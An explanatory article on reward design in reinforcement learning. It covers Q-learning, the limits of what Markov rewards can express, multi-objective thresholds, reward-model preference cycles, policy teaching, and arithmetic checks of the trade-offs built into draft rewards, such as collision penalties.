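# Reward design with a fixed environment: what changing the reward can and cannot do to learned behaviour

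## What the designer controls when the environment is fixed

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher total reward. A person usually writes the rule that produces the reward, but can rarely change how the environment responds to an action. In reward design, that person therefore changes what earns reward until the agent learns the wanted behaviour, or until it becomes clear that no change of reward will produce it.

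### A delivery robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a parcel along a corridor with three positions, numbered 1 to 3. Past position 3 is the delivery hatch. Past position 1 is a stairwell, where the trip ends without a delivery. The positions are the states, and in each one the robot has two actions, forward and back. The environment dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. In a dry corridor, moving forward from position 2 always leads to position 3. On a wet floor, the same action might take the robot to position 3 nine times in ten and leave it skidding in place otherwise. Changing the reward does not change these probabilities.

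The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. Here it gives 1 for entering the hatch and 0 for anything else. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go forward in every state. An episode is one trip from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step before it. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from position 1 to the hatch collects its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it turns back once on the way, it needs five steps, and the return drops to about 0.66.

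A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, Murphy (2024) calculates the correct values for this layout without the parcel. With γ = 0, only "forward" at position 3 has a nonzero value, because only the next step's reward counts. With γ = 1, going back from position 2 has the same value as going forward, because the robot can still deliver later and the delay doesn't reduce the return. With γ = 0.9, going forward from position 2 is worth 0.9 and going back is worth 0.73, so the shortest path is best.

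The learner is the learning algorithm together with its settings. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps a table of Q-values, typically all zero at the start, and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state the agent was in, *a* the action it took, *r* the reward it received and *s′* the state it landed in. The max term is the highest Q-value currently in the table for any action *a′* available in *s′*, or zero if the episode has ended. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on a single real step, and the step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes.

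In Murphy's worked example, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9, the Q-values stay at zero during the first episode until the last step, which sets the value of "forward" at position 3 to 1. The second episode sets "forward" at position 2 to 0.9, and the third sets "forward" at position 1 to 0.81. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes takes a random one, so that it keeps sampling the alternatives. If it tries every action in every state often enough, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the Q-values converge to the correct values.

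### Everything else on the designer's desk

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define the environment as a Markov decision process without its reward function. In their running example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a learning agent, Bob, and "perhaps" picks the discount factor too, but designers in practice have more to decide.

The designer chooses the learner, including its step size and how often it explores. She also chooses the state description, which is what the agent receives as its current state. If the robot's sensors give the same reading at positions 2 and 3, and it acts only on the current reading, no reward can teach it to behave differently at the two positions. One easy fix that Murphy describes is to treat the last few observations together as the state.

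The designer also chooses the starting policy, the behaviour the agent has before any learning. If the table begins with "forward" at 0.5 and "back" at 0, the robot heads towards the hatch on its first trip. Changing the reward can have a similar effect. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis on choosing rewards for limited agents, points out that adding a constant *c* to every reward shifts the discounted sum of an endless stream of rewards by *c*/(1 − γ), which for Q-learning works like starting the table higher or lower. Finally, the designer chooses the training situations. If every trip starts at position 3, the robot gets little practice at position 1.

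Researchers disagree about whether the designer controls the discount factor, γ. Murphy leaves it to the designer, just like the reward. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, treat it as part of the environment, so they cannot lower it to make Q-learning converge faster. They look instead for rewards that would still produce the right policy if the discount factor were smaller, and they find that such rewards tend to be quick to learn from. Which view is right probably depends on the task. If a late parcel really is worth less to the hospital, γ describes what the hospital wants, and changing it changes the task. If γ is there only to keep the sum of rewards finite, it is a setting of the learner. In practice, designers tend to treat it as a setting. Sorg notes that they frequently train Q-learning agents on discounted returns and then score them on undiscounted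 ones.

The usual reason for changing the reward first is that a human designer generally specifies it, while the dynamics are intrinsic to the environment. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, and call changing the reward while leaving the algorithm alone the "most simple and natural approach". Sowerby and colleagues call the reward function "arguably the most important knob" a designer has. The update rule supports this view because *r* is its only term that carries information about what the designer wants, apart from any preference for speed expressed by γ. A new reward function therefore feeds into every later estimate without any change to the learner's code.

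An experiment by Sowerby and colleagues illustrates how sensitive the best policy is to the choice of reward. They used a small textbook grid in which an agent walks to a goal past a patch of lava and slips sideways on one move in five. They drew roughly ten million reward functions by giving each square a random value between −1 and 1, and about 5,000 of them, or 0.05 per cent, made the intended policy the best one. Human designers do better than random draws. Still, a reward is easy to edit, which is a reason to try changing it first but doesn't show that it is at fault. Abel and colleagues also prove that for some tasks no standard (Markov) reward function works.

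### One number with two jobs

The designer's objective is what the designer wants achieved, while the reward is what the agent receives. In the textbook set-up they are the same, and Sorg objects that one function must then both evaluate the agent and guide its learning. Abel and colleagues take up this distinction, writing that reward can define the task and can also lay "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise says that the reward function is essential for defining the agent's goals and critically affects how fast the algorithm converges.

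These jobs are separable. The 5,000 correct reward functions in the lava grid all defined the same task, because the same policy was best under each, yet over 10,000 steps of Q-learning they differed widely in how often the agent preferred the right action. Sowerby and colleagues take a starker case from a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which compares a reward of 1 at the goal with a penalty of 1 for every step before it. Both make the shortest route best. But if the agent's value estimates all start at zero, the goal reward can leave it wandering for a time that grows exponentially with the number of states, because every action looks alike until it reaches the goal. Under the penalty, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones, and the time needed grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

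Here the hint sped up learning with no drawback, but hints often conflict with the task. Sorg's example is a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A reward for winning matches that objective exactly, but it arrives once a game and is hard to learn from. A reward for taking the opponent's queen arrives sooner and more often, but taking queens is not the designer's goal, and the program may learn to chase them in positions where the chase loses the game. A purist would reward only the win and put the hints elsewhere, such as in the starting Q-values.

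Sorg instead uses two reward functions. The designer keeps one for scoring and searches for another to give to the agent, choosing whichever leads to the best score on the first. In one test, a Q-learning agent lives on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer's score is 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1 for each fish, but catching a fish means carrying a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes far longer to learn. Sorg kept this scoring fixed and searched for the best reward to give the agent in lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Up to 25,000 steps, the best choice produced an agent that got almost all its score from worms. From 26,000 steps on, it produced one that fished. In lifetimes beyond 40,000 steps, the agent given the separate reward scored about 450 points more than one given the designer's own scoring, even after Sorg had shifted that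 scoring by the most helpful constant.

Changing the reward helps by compensating for the agent's limits. Sorg found that the designer's own reward was enough when the agent had no trouble maximising it. A hint in the reward that helps one learner may therefore not suit another.

In principle, hints in the reward can specify the entire policy. Sorg describes a reward of 0 for the action the designer would have chosen in each state and −1 for any other, which makes the intended policy the best one whatever the dynamics are. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what the agent was supposed to find out. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is the opposite extreme. The best policy then depends entirely on the dynamics, and whether the agent finds it depends on the learner.

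### When one number is not enough

Designers often care about several things in one task. Ding and colleagues work with vector rewards, which give the agent one number per objective after each step. The hospital might want parcels to arrive, and to arrive quickly, so each step would yield one number for delivery and a negative number for minutes spent. Returns and Q-values then become vectors too, and vectors such as (1, −12) and (0.8, −3) have no ranking until someone decides how minutes trade against parcels. The utility function specifies that trade-off and so ranks the vectors.

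The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, which turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward. But a weighted sum can miss the policy the designer wants. Suppose the robot has three routes. The main corridor always works and takes 12 minutes, the courtyard works nine times in ten and takes 9, and the loading bay works eight times in ten and takes 3. The hospital wants at least 85 per cent of parcels delivered, as fast as possible, and the courtyard is the fastest route that meets this target. If a delivery is worth *w* minutes, however, the loading bay scores highest for every *w* below 45 and the main corridor for every *w* above it, so no weight selects the courtyard. Ding and colleagues state the general result that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies whose average returns lie in a dent in the frontier of best trade-offs. If the robot can choose routes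 at random, the courtyard is no longer the best option. Taking the main corridor on one trip in four and the loading bay on the rest would also deliver 85 per cent, in just over five minutes on average.

The hospital's requirement is a utility threshold, a minimum level of one objective that a policy must reach before other objectives count. Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) considers only the options that meet the threshold, then chooses the one that does best on the remaining objective. In the hospital's case, this rule selects the courtyard directly.

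The designer must also decide whether a threshold applies to average returns or to each episode. Under scalarised expected return (SER), the designer averages the returns over many episodes and applies the utility function to the averages, which is what "85 per cent of parcels" means. The alternative is to apply the function to each episode and then average the results. On a single trip the delivery number is either 0 or 1, so thresholds of 0.85 and 0.2 would have the same effect. Ding and colleagues recommend the per-episode version for cases like a patient choosing a treatment, who has little use for good results on average, and SER for cases like a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year.

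Thresholds also make learning harder. When the utility function has a threshold, the value of an episode is no longer the sum of the values earned at each step. The agent therefore has to take into account what it has already collected when choosing its next action, and the designer has to add some record of past rewards to the state description. Even that may not be enough. In Space Traders, a two-step shipping task, Ding and colleagues found a new reward that led the learner to the right policy, but the benefit disappeared when they added one state.

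### The same parts in a language model

Murphy describes the training of language models in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. The dynamics consist of adding the new token to the end of the text. One can also treat the entire response as a single action, so that each episode has one state and one decision. When the model can use tools such as web search, the dynamics also include the tools' outputs, which the designer may not control.

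The reward comes from a grader that scores the finished response. For mathematics and code, the grader may be a short program that compares the answer with a known one or runs tests. For summaries or poems, designers commonly fit a second model to people's judgements of which of two responses is better, or ask another language model to judge. Rewarding only the final answer specifies the task but gives a sparse signal. Grading the intermediate steps of a proof gives denser feedback, but Murphy describes the grader this requires as typically harder to train.

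Here too, the effect of a reward depends on the learner. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025, with an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, often about eight, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore changes nothing. If all the responses fail, none scores above the average and the prompt contributes no learning from the reward, much like the corridor robot's trips before it first reaches the hatch.

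The designer also chooses the prompts, which serve as the training situations, and the starting model, which serves as the initial policy. The choice of initial policy matters much more here than when learning starts from a table of zeros. Murphy reports that reinforcement learning can amplify habits such as self-checking if the starting model already has them to some extent, and cites an experiment in which a model without such patterns in its earlier training did not acquire them from reinforcement learning. The starting model often affects the reward too. Because training can overfit to the grader, designers usually subtract from the grader's score a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from their starting values. The designer has to set the weight of this penalty.

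## Check that some reward can produce the behaviour

A designer can spend a long time adjusting a reward for a goal that no reward function can express. If the task is small and its dynamics are known, she can first check whether a suitable reward function exists. This depends on how she states the goal. Any single policy can be expressed by a reward function, but some sets and rankings of policies cannot.

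### A single policy always has a reward

Suppose the designer has chosen one deterministic policy, which fixes one action for each state. If the reward can depend on both the state and the action, she can set it to 1 whenever the agent takes the chosen action and 0 otherwise. In a task that never ends, an agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Any departure from the policy lowers the return, whatever the dynamics are.

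In a task that ends, the same reward can discourage the agent from finishing. The corridor robot earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 by going straight to the hatch, but about 5.3 by moving back and forth between positions 1 and 2 forever, since every second step is a rewarded "forward". Sorg's reward of 0 and −1 removes this incentive to linger.

Since the designer has to know the policy already, she could just as well program it directly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" when the goal is a single policy. They add that learners rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward also has to rank flawed policies sensibly. The 0/−1 reward ranks them badly. In the corridor, a trip that turns back twice at position 2 and then delivers the parcel scores −1.63, which is lower than the −1 for a trip straight into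 the stairwell.

### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues study goals that leave the agent more freedom. The designer may name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies, or rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. The rankings can be partial, so she needn't compare every pair. For example, a ranking of trajectories can express the goal of reaching the exit safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

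Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). A policy's value is its average return from the start state. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. They prove that each of the three kinds of goal includes instances that no Markov reward can express.

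Their main example has two states and two actions. Suppose a hospital robot alternates forever between two ward doors, A and B. At each door it can chime or stay silent, and neither choice affects where it goes next. The hospital wants a chime at exactly one door and doesn't mind which.

Let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be the discounted numbers of visits to the two doors, which are the same under every policy. Write V(chime, silent) for the value of chiming at A and staying silent at B. This value is *d*<sub>A</sub> times the reward for chiming at A plus *d*<sub>B</sub> times the reward for silence at B. Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

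$$V(\text{chime},\text{silent}) + V(\text{silent},\text{chime}) = V(\text{chime},\text{chime}) + V(\text{silent},\text{silent}),$$

because each side contains every door–action pair exactly once. If both acceptable policies have the highest value, V\*, the left side is 2V\*. The two unacceptable policies must then also add up to 2V\*, and since neither can exceed V\*, both equal it. Any reward that makes the two good policies optimal therefore makes the two bad ones optimal too.

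Abel and colleagues also allow a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. No reward meets this standard in the example either, because the two good values would have to add up to more than the two bad ones, which is impossible. If the hospital instead wants a chime at *at least* one door, no reward meets the strict standard, but a reward of 1 per chime meets the looser one, since only the silent robot earns nothing.

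Changing the dynamics or the discount factor doesn't make the "exactly one" task expressible either. The general reason, given by Skalse and Abate, is that all optimal policies share the same Q-values, so an action that is best in one state stays best whatever the agent does elsewhere. A set of policies can therefore be the optimal set for some reward only if it consists of every policy that keeps to a separate list of allowed actions for each state.

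With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them. Only the 324 pairs (one in ten) that differ in a single state meet this condition. The condition also means that no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would do equally well.

The hospital has two easy solutions. It can accept chiming at A, which turns the goal into a single policy. Or the designer can add the robot's last action to the state description and give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite, which produces a chime at every second door. Reward machines, which are small automata that track what has happened in an episode so far, generalise the second solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as holding enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward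 back into a Markov one, so that standard learning algorithms work.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. If the robot can find itself on any square, a reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal makes every direction optimal on every square, so zigzags are optimal too. If the robot always starts on the same square and never slips, the designer can reward any move on the starting square, moving right on the squares to the right of the start, moving up on the squares above it, and so on. The robot will then travel straight. The reward still fails by the strict definition, because a policy that would turn left on some square it never visits earns just as much.

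The same failure occurs in a simpler task, where the designer wants a particular action in a state the agent cannot reach. Whatever the reward, that action does not affect the value of the start state. The failure is harmless as long as the state remains unreachable.

### Computing a reward, or showing that none exists

For a finite task with known dynamics, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards:

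$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Here ρ<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*. The dynamics and the policy fix these counts, so only the rewards are unknown. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It lists the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
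2. It computes the visit counts ρ for the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. It requires all acceptable policies to have equal values, and every fringe policy to fall below them by at least a margin ε.
4. It uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find the rewards with the largest ε. If ε is positive, it returns those rewards. Otherwise no suitable reward exists.

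Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. One can turn any policy into the best one by changing the action in one state at a time, improving the policy with each change. A path from an unacceptable policy to the best one has to cross the fringe, so if every policy on the fringe is worse than the acceptable ones, every policy beyond it is too.

For the robot that should chime at exactly one door, the fringe consists of the two unacceptable policies. Adding their constraints gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports failure. If the hospital decides that the robot should chime only at A, the algorithm can return a reward of 1 for chiming at A and 1 for staying silent at B. With γ = 0.9, rewards limited to between 0 and 1, and a patrol that starts at A, the margin is 4.74, which is the discounted number of visits to door B.

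The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be large. A task with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, too many to rank one by one. The polynomial running time also depends on letting the rewards take any value. If the designer restricts them to 0 and 1, finding a reward that produces a given ranking becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

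Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, to see how often no suitable reward exists. The environments had four states, three actions and random dynamics, except for the feature being varied. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward. Clearly more sets had a reward under the looser standard than under the strict one, and the share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from each other. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets are also unlike most real goals. The policies a hospital would accept are probably more alike than random ones, which makes a suitable reward more likely to exist.

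In a second experiment, they computed a reward for a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, where 35 per cent of moves slip sideways. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire and rely on slips to get past it. Q-learning soon found one of them under the computed reward. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The computed reward had an advantage because it was derived from policies the designer had already chosen as acceptable.

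### One reward for several environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another with the same states and actions. In an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability and has two buttons. In one building, button 1 keeps the agent in its current room and button 2 moves it to the other. In a second building, the buttons do the reverse. The task in both buildings is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2.

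In the first building, these presses take the agent to room 1 and keep it there, so a reward of 1 for being in room 1 and −1 for room 2 works. In the second building, the same presses take it to room 2, so the two rewards must be swapped. No reward that depends only on the room works in both buildings. Rewarding the button presses themselves would work, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions. A designer who can list the possible environments can combine the constraints from all of them in one linear program, which finds a shared reward if there is one.

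Some goals depend directly on the environment's dynamics. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it does. In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise entering them, but no single reward expresses this goal under all dynamics. Skalse and Abate consider the one-environment solution unsatisfactory because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Their objection is weaker if the environment is fixed and small enough to map.

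### Thresholds and caution about risk

Goals with several objectives usually call for a ranking of policies, and the limits on what a reward can do are tighter for rankings. The hospital, for example, wanted at least 85 per cent of its parcels delivered, and then as much speed as possible. The loading bay (80 per cent in 3 minutes) ranks below the main corridor (100 per cent in 12 minutes) because it misses the target. A robot that chooses between the two routes by tossing a coin delivers 90 per cent in 7.5 minutes on average, so it ranks above both. No single reward can produce this ranking, because under any reward the coin-tossing robot's value is the average of the two routes' values, which can't exceed both.

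Skalse and Abate prove in general that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets, this excludes maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another, giving one objective strict priority, and judging a policy by its worst objective. If the designer already knows that she wants the courtyard route, she can still reward the robot for choosing it. The theorem matters when she wants the robot to work out the best route from the deliveries and the minutes, because she then needs to keep the objectives separate and use a learner designed for multiple objectives.

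Caution about risk runs into a similar limit. Suppose the designer prefers a policy that always returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this by averaging a concave function of the return, such as its square root, so that each extra unit counts for less. With the square root, the first unit adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41, so the reward for a unit has to depend on what the agent has already collected. A Markov reward can't do this unless the state includes a running total. Skalse and Abate show that when γ is at least 0.5 and any sequence of states and actions is possible, the only transformations of the return that a new Markov reward can achieve are rescaling it and adding a constant.

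Environments that branch like a tree are an exception. Each state can be reached in only one way, so the state itself records the history. The designer can then attach any transformed total to the end of each branch, although that reward won't carry over to another environment.

A 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues explains these cases. It gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences, according to the summary in Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists the five conditions as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference.

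Completeness means that the designer can compare any two options, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence, which the hospital's threshold violates, means that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change their order. Continuity rules out an objective so important that no gain elsewhere can make up for the smallest loss in it. Temporal γ-indifference means, roughly, that putting the same step in front of two outcomes shrinks the preference between them by the discount factor and changes nothing else. The "exactly one door" goal violates this because what the robot did at A changes what the hospital wants at B.

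*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the assumption that preferences are continuous. It identifies a practical condition under which preferences need a two-part reward instead of a single one, with the second part breaking ties in the first. Optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the single-reward case. The paper shows that this isn't true when the designer maximises one objective subject to a limit on another, which is a reason to prefer the two-part reward if either formulation would do.

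Abel and Ho compare a wider range of ways to state goals and list average-reward, risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic (strict-priority) goals as more expressive than Markov reward. The advantage of Markov reward is that it works with many existing planning and learning algorithms.

### Preferences about a language model's answers

A language model's state contains the whole text so far, so writing a response is a branching task. The designer can assign any reward to any complete response, and a grader that reads the whole text can reward "exactly one of each". The limit applies again when a goal spans several prompts. Suppose a publisher accepts British or American spelling, as long as every answer uses the same one. If a grader that scores one response at a time makes both consistent British and consistent American spelling optimal, it also makes switching between them from one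 prompt to the next optimal.

A different problem arises when the designer fits the grader to people's comparisons. Suppose three reviewers rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of this kind, with one prompt and three responses.

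People may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two answers' rewards as the log odds that people prefer the first. Each majority then implies a difference of 0.69, so the three differences should add up to 2.08. But the differences around a cycle always add up to zero, whatever the rewards are. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which no longer reflects any of the majorities. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives this obstruction from the labels alone, so a better fitting method won't remove it. A designer can look for such cycles in her comparison data before training on it.

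### When changing the reward has a cost

So far the designer could choose any reward she liked. In policy teaching, she starts from an existing reward and tries to keep her changes small. She may do this because changes cost money, as when she offers passengers discounts, or because the existing reward already describes the task.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who wants to rule out certain actions in certain states without requiring a particular policy. The designer minimises the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards, minus a weight times the agent's performance under the original reward. Under the new reward, every policy within a margin ε of the best must avoid the forbidden actions in the states it visits.

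If actions don't affect transitions, the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose that in one state the forbidden action has a reward of 10, the best permitted action has 6, and another has 2, and that the best permitted action must end up ahead of the forbidden one by 2. Lowering the forbidden action's reward to 4 changes the rewards by a Euclidean distance of 6. Lowering it to 7 and raising the best permitted action's reward to 9 changes them by only √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, which is the smallest change that works. The third action's reward is already low enough to leave alone.

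When actions do affect transitions, the problem becomes NP-hard, and even approximating the lowest cost is hard. Banihashem and colleagues can efficiently approximate the lowest-cost way to impose a complete policy, even though this asks more of the agent than ruling out a few actions. Ruling out actions is harder because the designer must also choose among the permitted policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

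The paper's practical method starts with the permitted policy that performs best under the original reward and estimates how much the reward must change to make that policy optimal. It then tries forbidding the policy's actions one state at a time, and keeps a replacement policy if the total objective improves. In one test, an agent on a line of states could earn 50, 10 or 5 at three goals, and the designer had to rule out the action leading to the 50. Steering the agent to the 10 gave an objective of 14.96, where lower is better. The search steered it to the 5 instead and lowered the objective to 3.82, because inducing that behaviour required a much smaller change to the reward. In a grid where the agent had to avoid a cliff edge, the search found nothing better than the policy it started with. A designer who considers only performance may therefore change the reward far more than necessary,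 though not in every task.

These calculations assume an agent that picks a policy at or near the optimum. People are less consistent, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Advancement*, model them as choosing each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>Q</sup>, where Q is the action's Q-value. Such an agent will follow any target policy π<sub>t</sub> that gives every action some probability, if the designer raises its Q-values by

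$$\Delta Q(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a\,|\,s) - Q_o^{\pi_t}(s,a) + \beta(s)$$

Here *Q*<sub>o</sub> is the Q-value under the original reward if the agent follows the target policy, and β(*s*) is any number the designer chooses for each state. A reward can easily induce this agent to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, although no Markov reward can make that the only optimal policy for a perfect maximiser. Whether a reward can produce a behaviour therefore depends partly on the agent learning from it.

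Because β can be chosen freely, infinitely many rewards work, at different costs. If two bus routes are worth 4 and 1 to a passenger, adding 3 to the second splits the traffic evenly, and so does adding 1 to the first and 4 to the second. Wu and colleagues search for the cheapest option within limits on each payment, and some targets can't be reached within those limits. For example, paying every car owner $10,000 per trip might fill the buses, but no city could afford it.

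With an artificial learner, the designer also has to consider what it will have learned by the time training stops. Like Sorg, *RDA* (2026) judges a reward by the policy a given learning algorithm ends up with, and it scores that policy against the designer's instruction. A reward can pass the linear-programming test and still lead the algorithm to a policy that scores poorly.

One response is to change the reward as the learner improves. In the adaptive method of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in each round a teacher examines the learner's current policy and chooses the reward that should help it most, and the learner then trains on that reward. Two learners with different policies can therefore receive different rewards for the same task. The teacher chooses from a restricted set of rewards, such as those that people can read as a short tree of rules. The teacher may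 also require that any policy that is optimal under the new reward is optimal under the original one (potential-based shaping is one way to ensure this). These restrictions leave fewer rewards to choose from, so the designer has to check again that a suitable one remains. The method also needs a teacher who already knows an optimal policy, so it suits educational games and training simulators, where an expert knows the solution. For tasks that nobody has solved, the thesis proposes a different method in which the agent learns its own additional rewards as it explores.

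## Write the reward and check the trade-offs it implies

Knowing that a suitable reward exists doesn't tell designers what to write, and they often build in trade-offs they didn't intend. They can find many of these with simple arithmetic before training the agent.

### Compare whole trips

A designer can check a draft reward in five steps.

1. She states her objective as a measure that she will use only to evaluate the trained agent.
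2. She writes the simplest reward that pays for the outcome she wants.
3. She lists several whole trajectories from best to worst, including failures and doing nothing.
4. She computes the return of each one.
5. She compares the two orders. If they disagree, she corrects the reward or reconsiders her list.

Suppose the hospital robot has to cross a 40-metre corridor with trolleys in it, and the hospital will judge it by its weekly deliveries and collisions. The simplest reward gives 1 for a delivery, −10 for a collision and 0 for anything else. A collision ends the trip. A colleague fears that the robot will rarely reach the hatch by chance and suggests adding 1 for every metre of progress. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

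| Trip, from best to worst | Simplest reward | With 1 per metre added |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | 1 | 41 |
| Stays at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Stops halfway and blocks the corridor | 0 | 20 |
| Hits a trolley halfway | −10 | 10 |

The simplest reward has one flaw: it scores staying at the dock the same as blocking the corridor. A small penalty for blocking would fix this. The colleague's reward gets two of the six pairwise comparisons wrong. A robot that crashes halfway gains 20 for progress and loses 10, so it scores higher than one that never left the dock.

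Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same fault in published rewards for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, studied ten in detail, and could estimate returns for nine of those. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked.

At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded a particular way of driving, for example with a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes and to keep any hints about how to drive in a separate function. They also warn against omitting outcomes or counting them twice. A reward with no term for passenger comfort does not penalise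 hard braking, while one that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice.

### How much risk the reward accepts

Ranking single trips doesn't account for how often each one happens. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. The two cars make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather commute in the second. A designer can catch such cases by adding mixtures of trips to her list.

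The indifference check compares a safe option with a risky one that may succeed or fail. Under the simplest reward, a trip that ends in a collision with probability *q* has an average return of

$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times(-10) = 1 - 11q$$

Staying at the dock returns 0, so the robot should go whenever *q* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The designer then asks the hospital whether it would accept a collision on one trip in twelve, which it surely wouldn't. If its limit is one in 10,000, the penalty has to be 9,999. The return for refusing also changes the threshold. If the hospital counts an undelivered parcel as a loss of 1, then with the original collision penalty the robot should go whenever *q* is below 2 in 11.

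Knox and colleagues converted the break-even point of each of nine driving rewards into kilometres per collision. Under even the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still break even. Their crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,000 before any of the rewards required a car to be safer than those drivers. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply.

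A low penalty also has a practical advantage early in training. A robot that collides on one early trip in twenty averages 0.45 per trip with a penalty of 10 and about −499 with a penalty of 9,999. With the larger penalty, it may learn to stay at the dock and never practise. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. With both methods, the agent eventually trains on the reward the designer wants.

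Choosing the true value is easier if all outcomes are measured in the same unit. Knox and colleagues propose using money, and note that the US Department of Transportation put the value of preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a delivery is worth $5 to the hospital and a collision costs it $50,000, the collision penalty should be 10,000 times the reward for a delivery.

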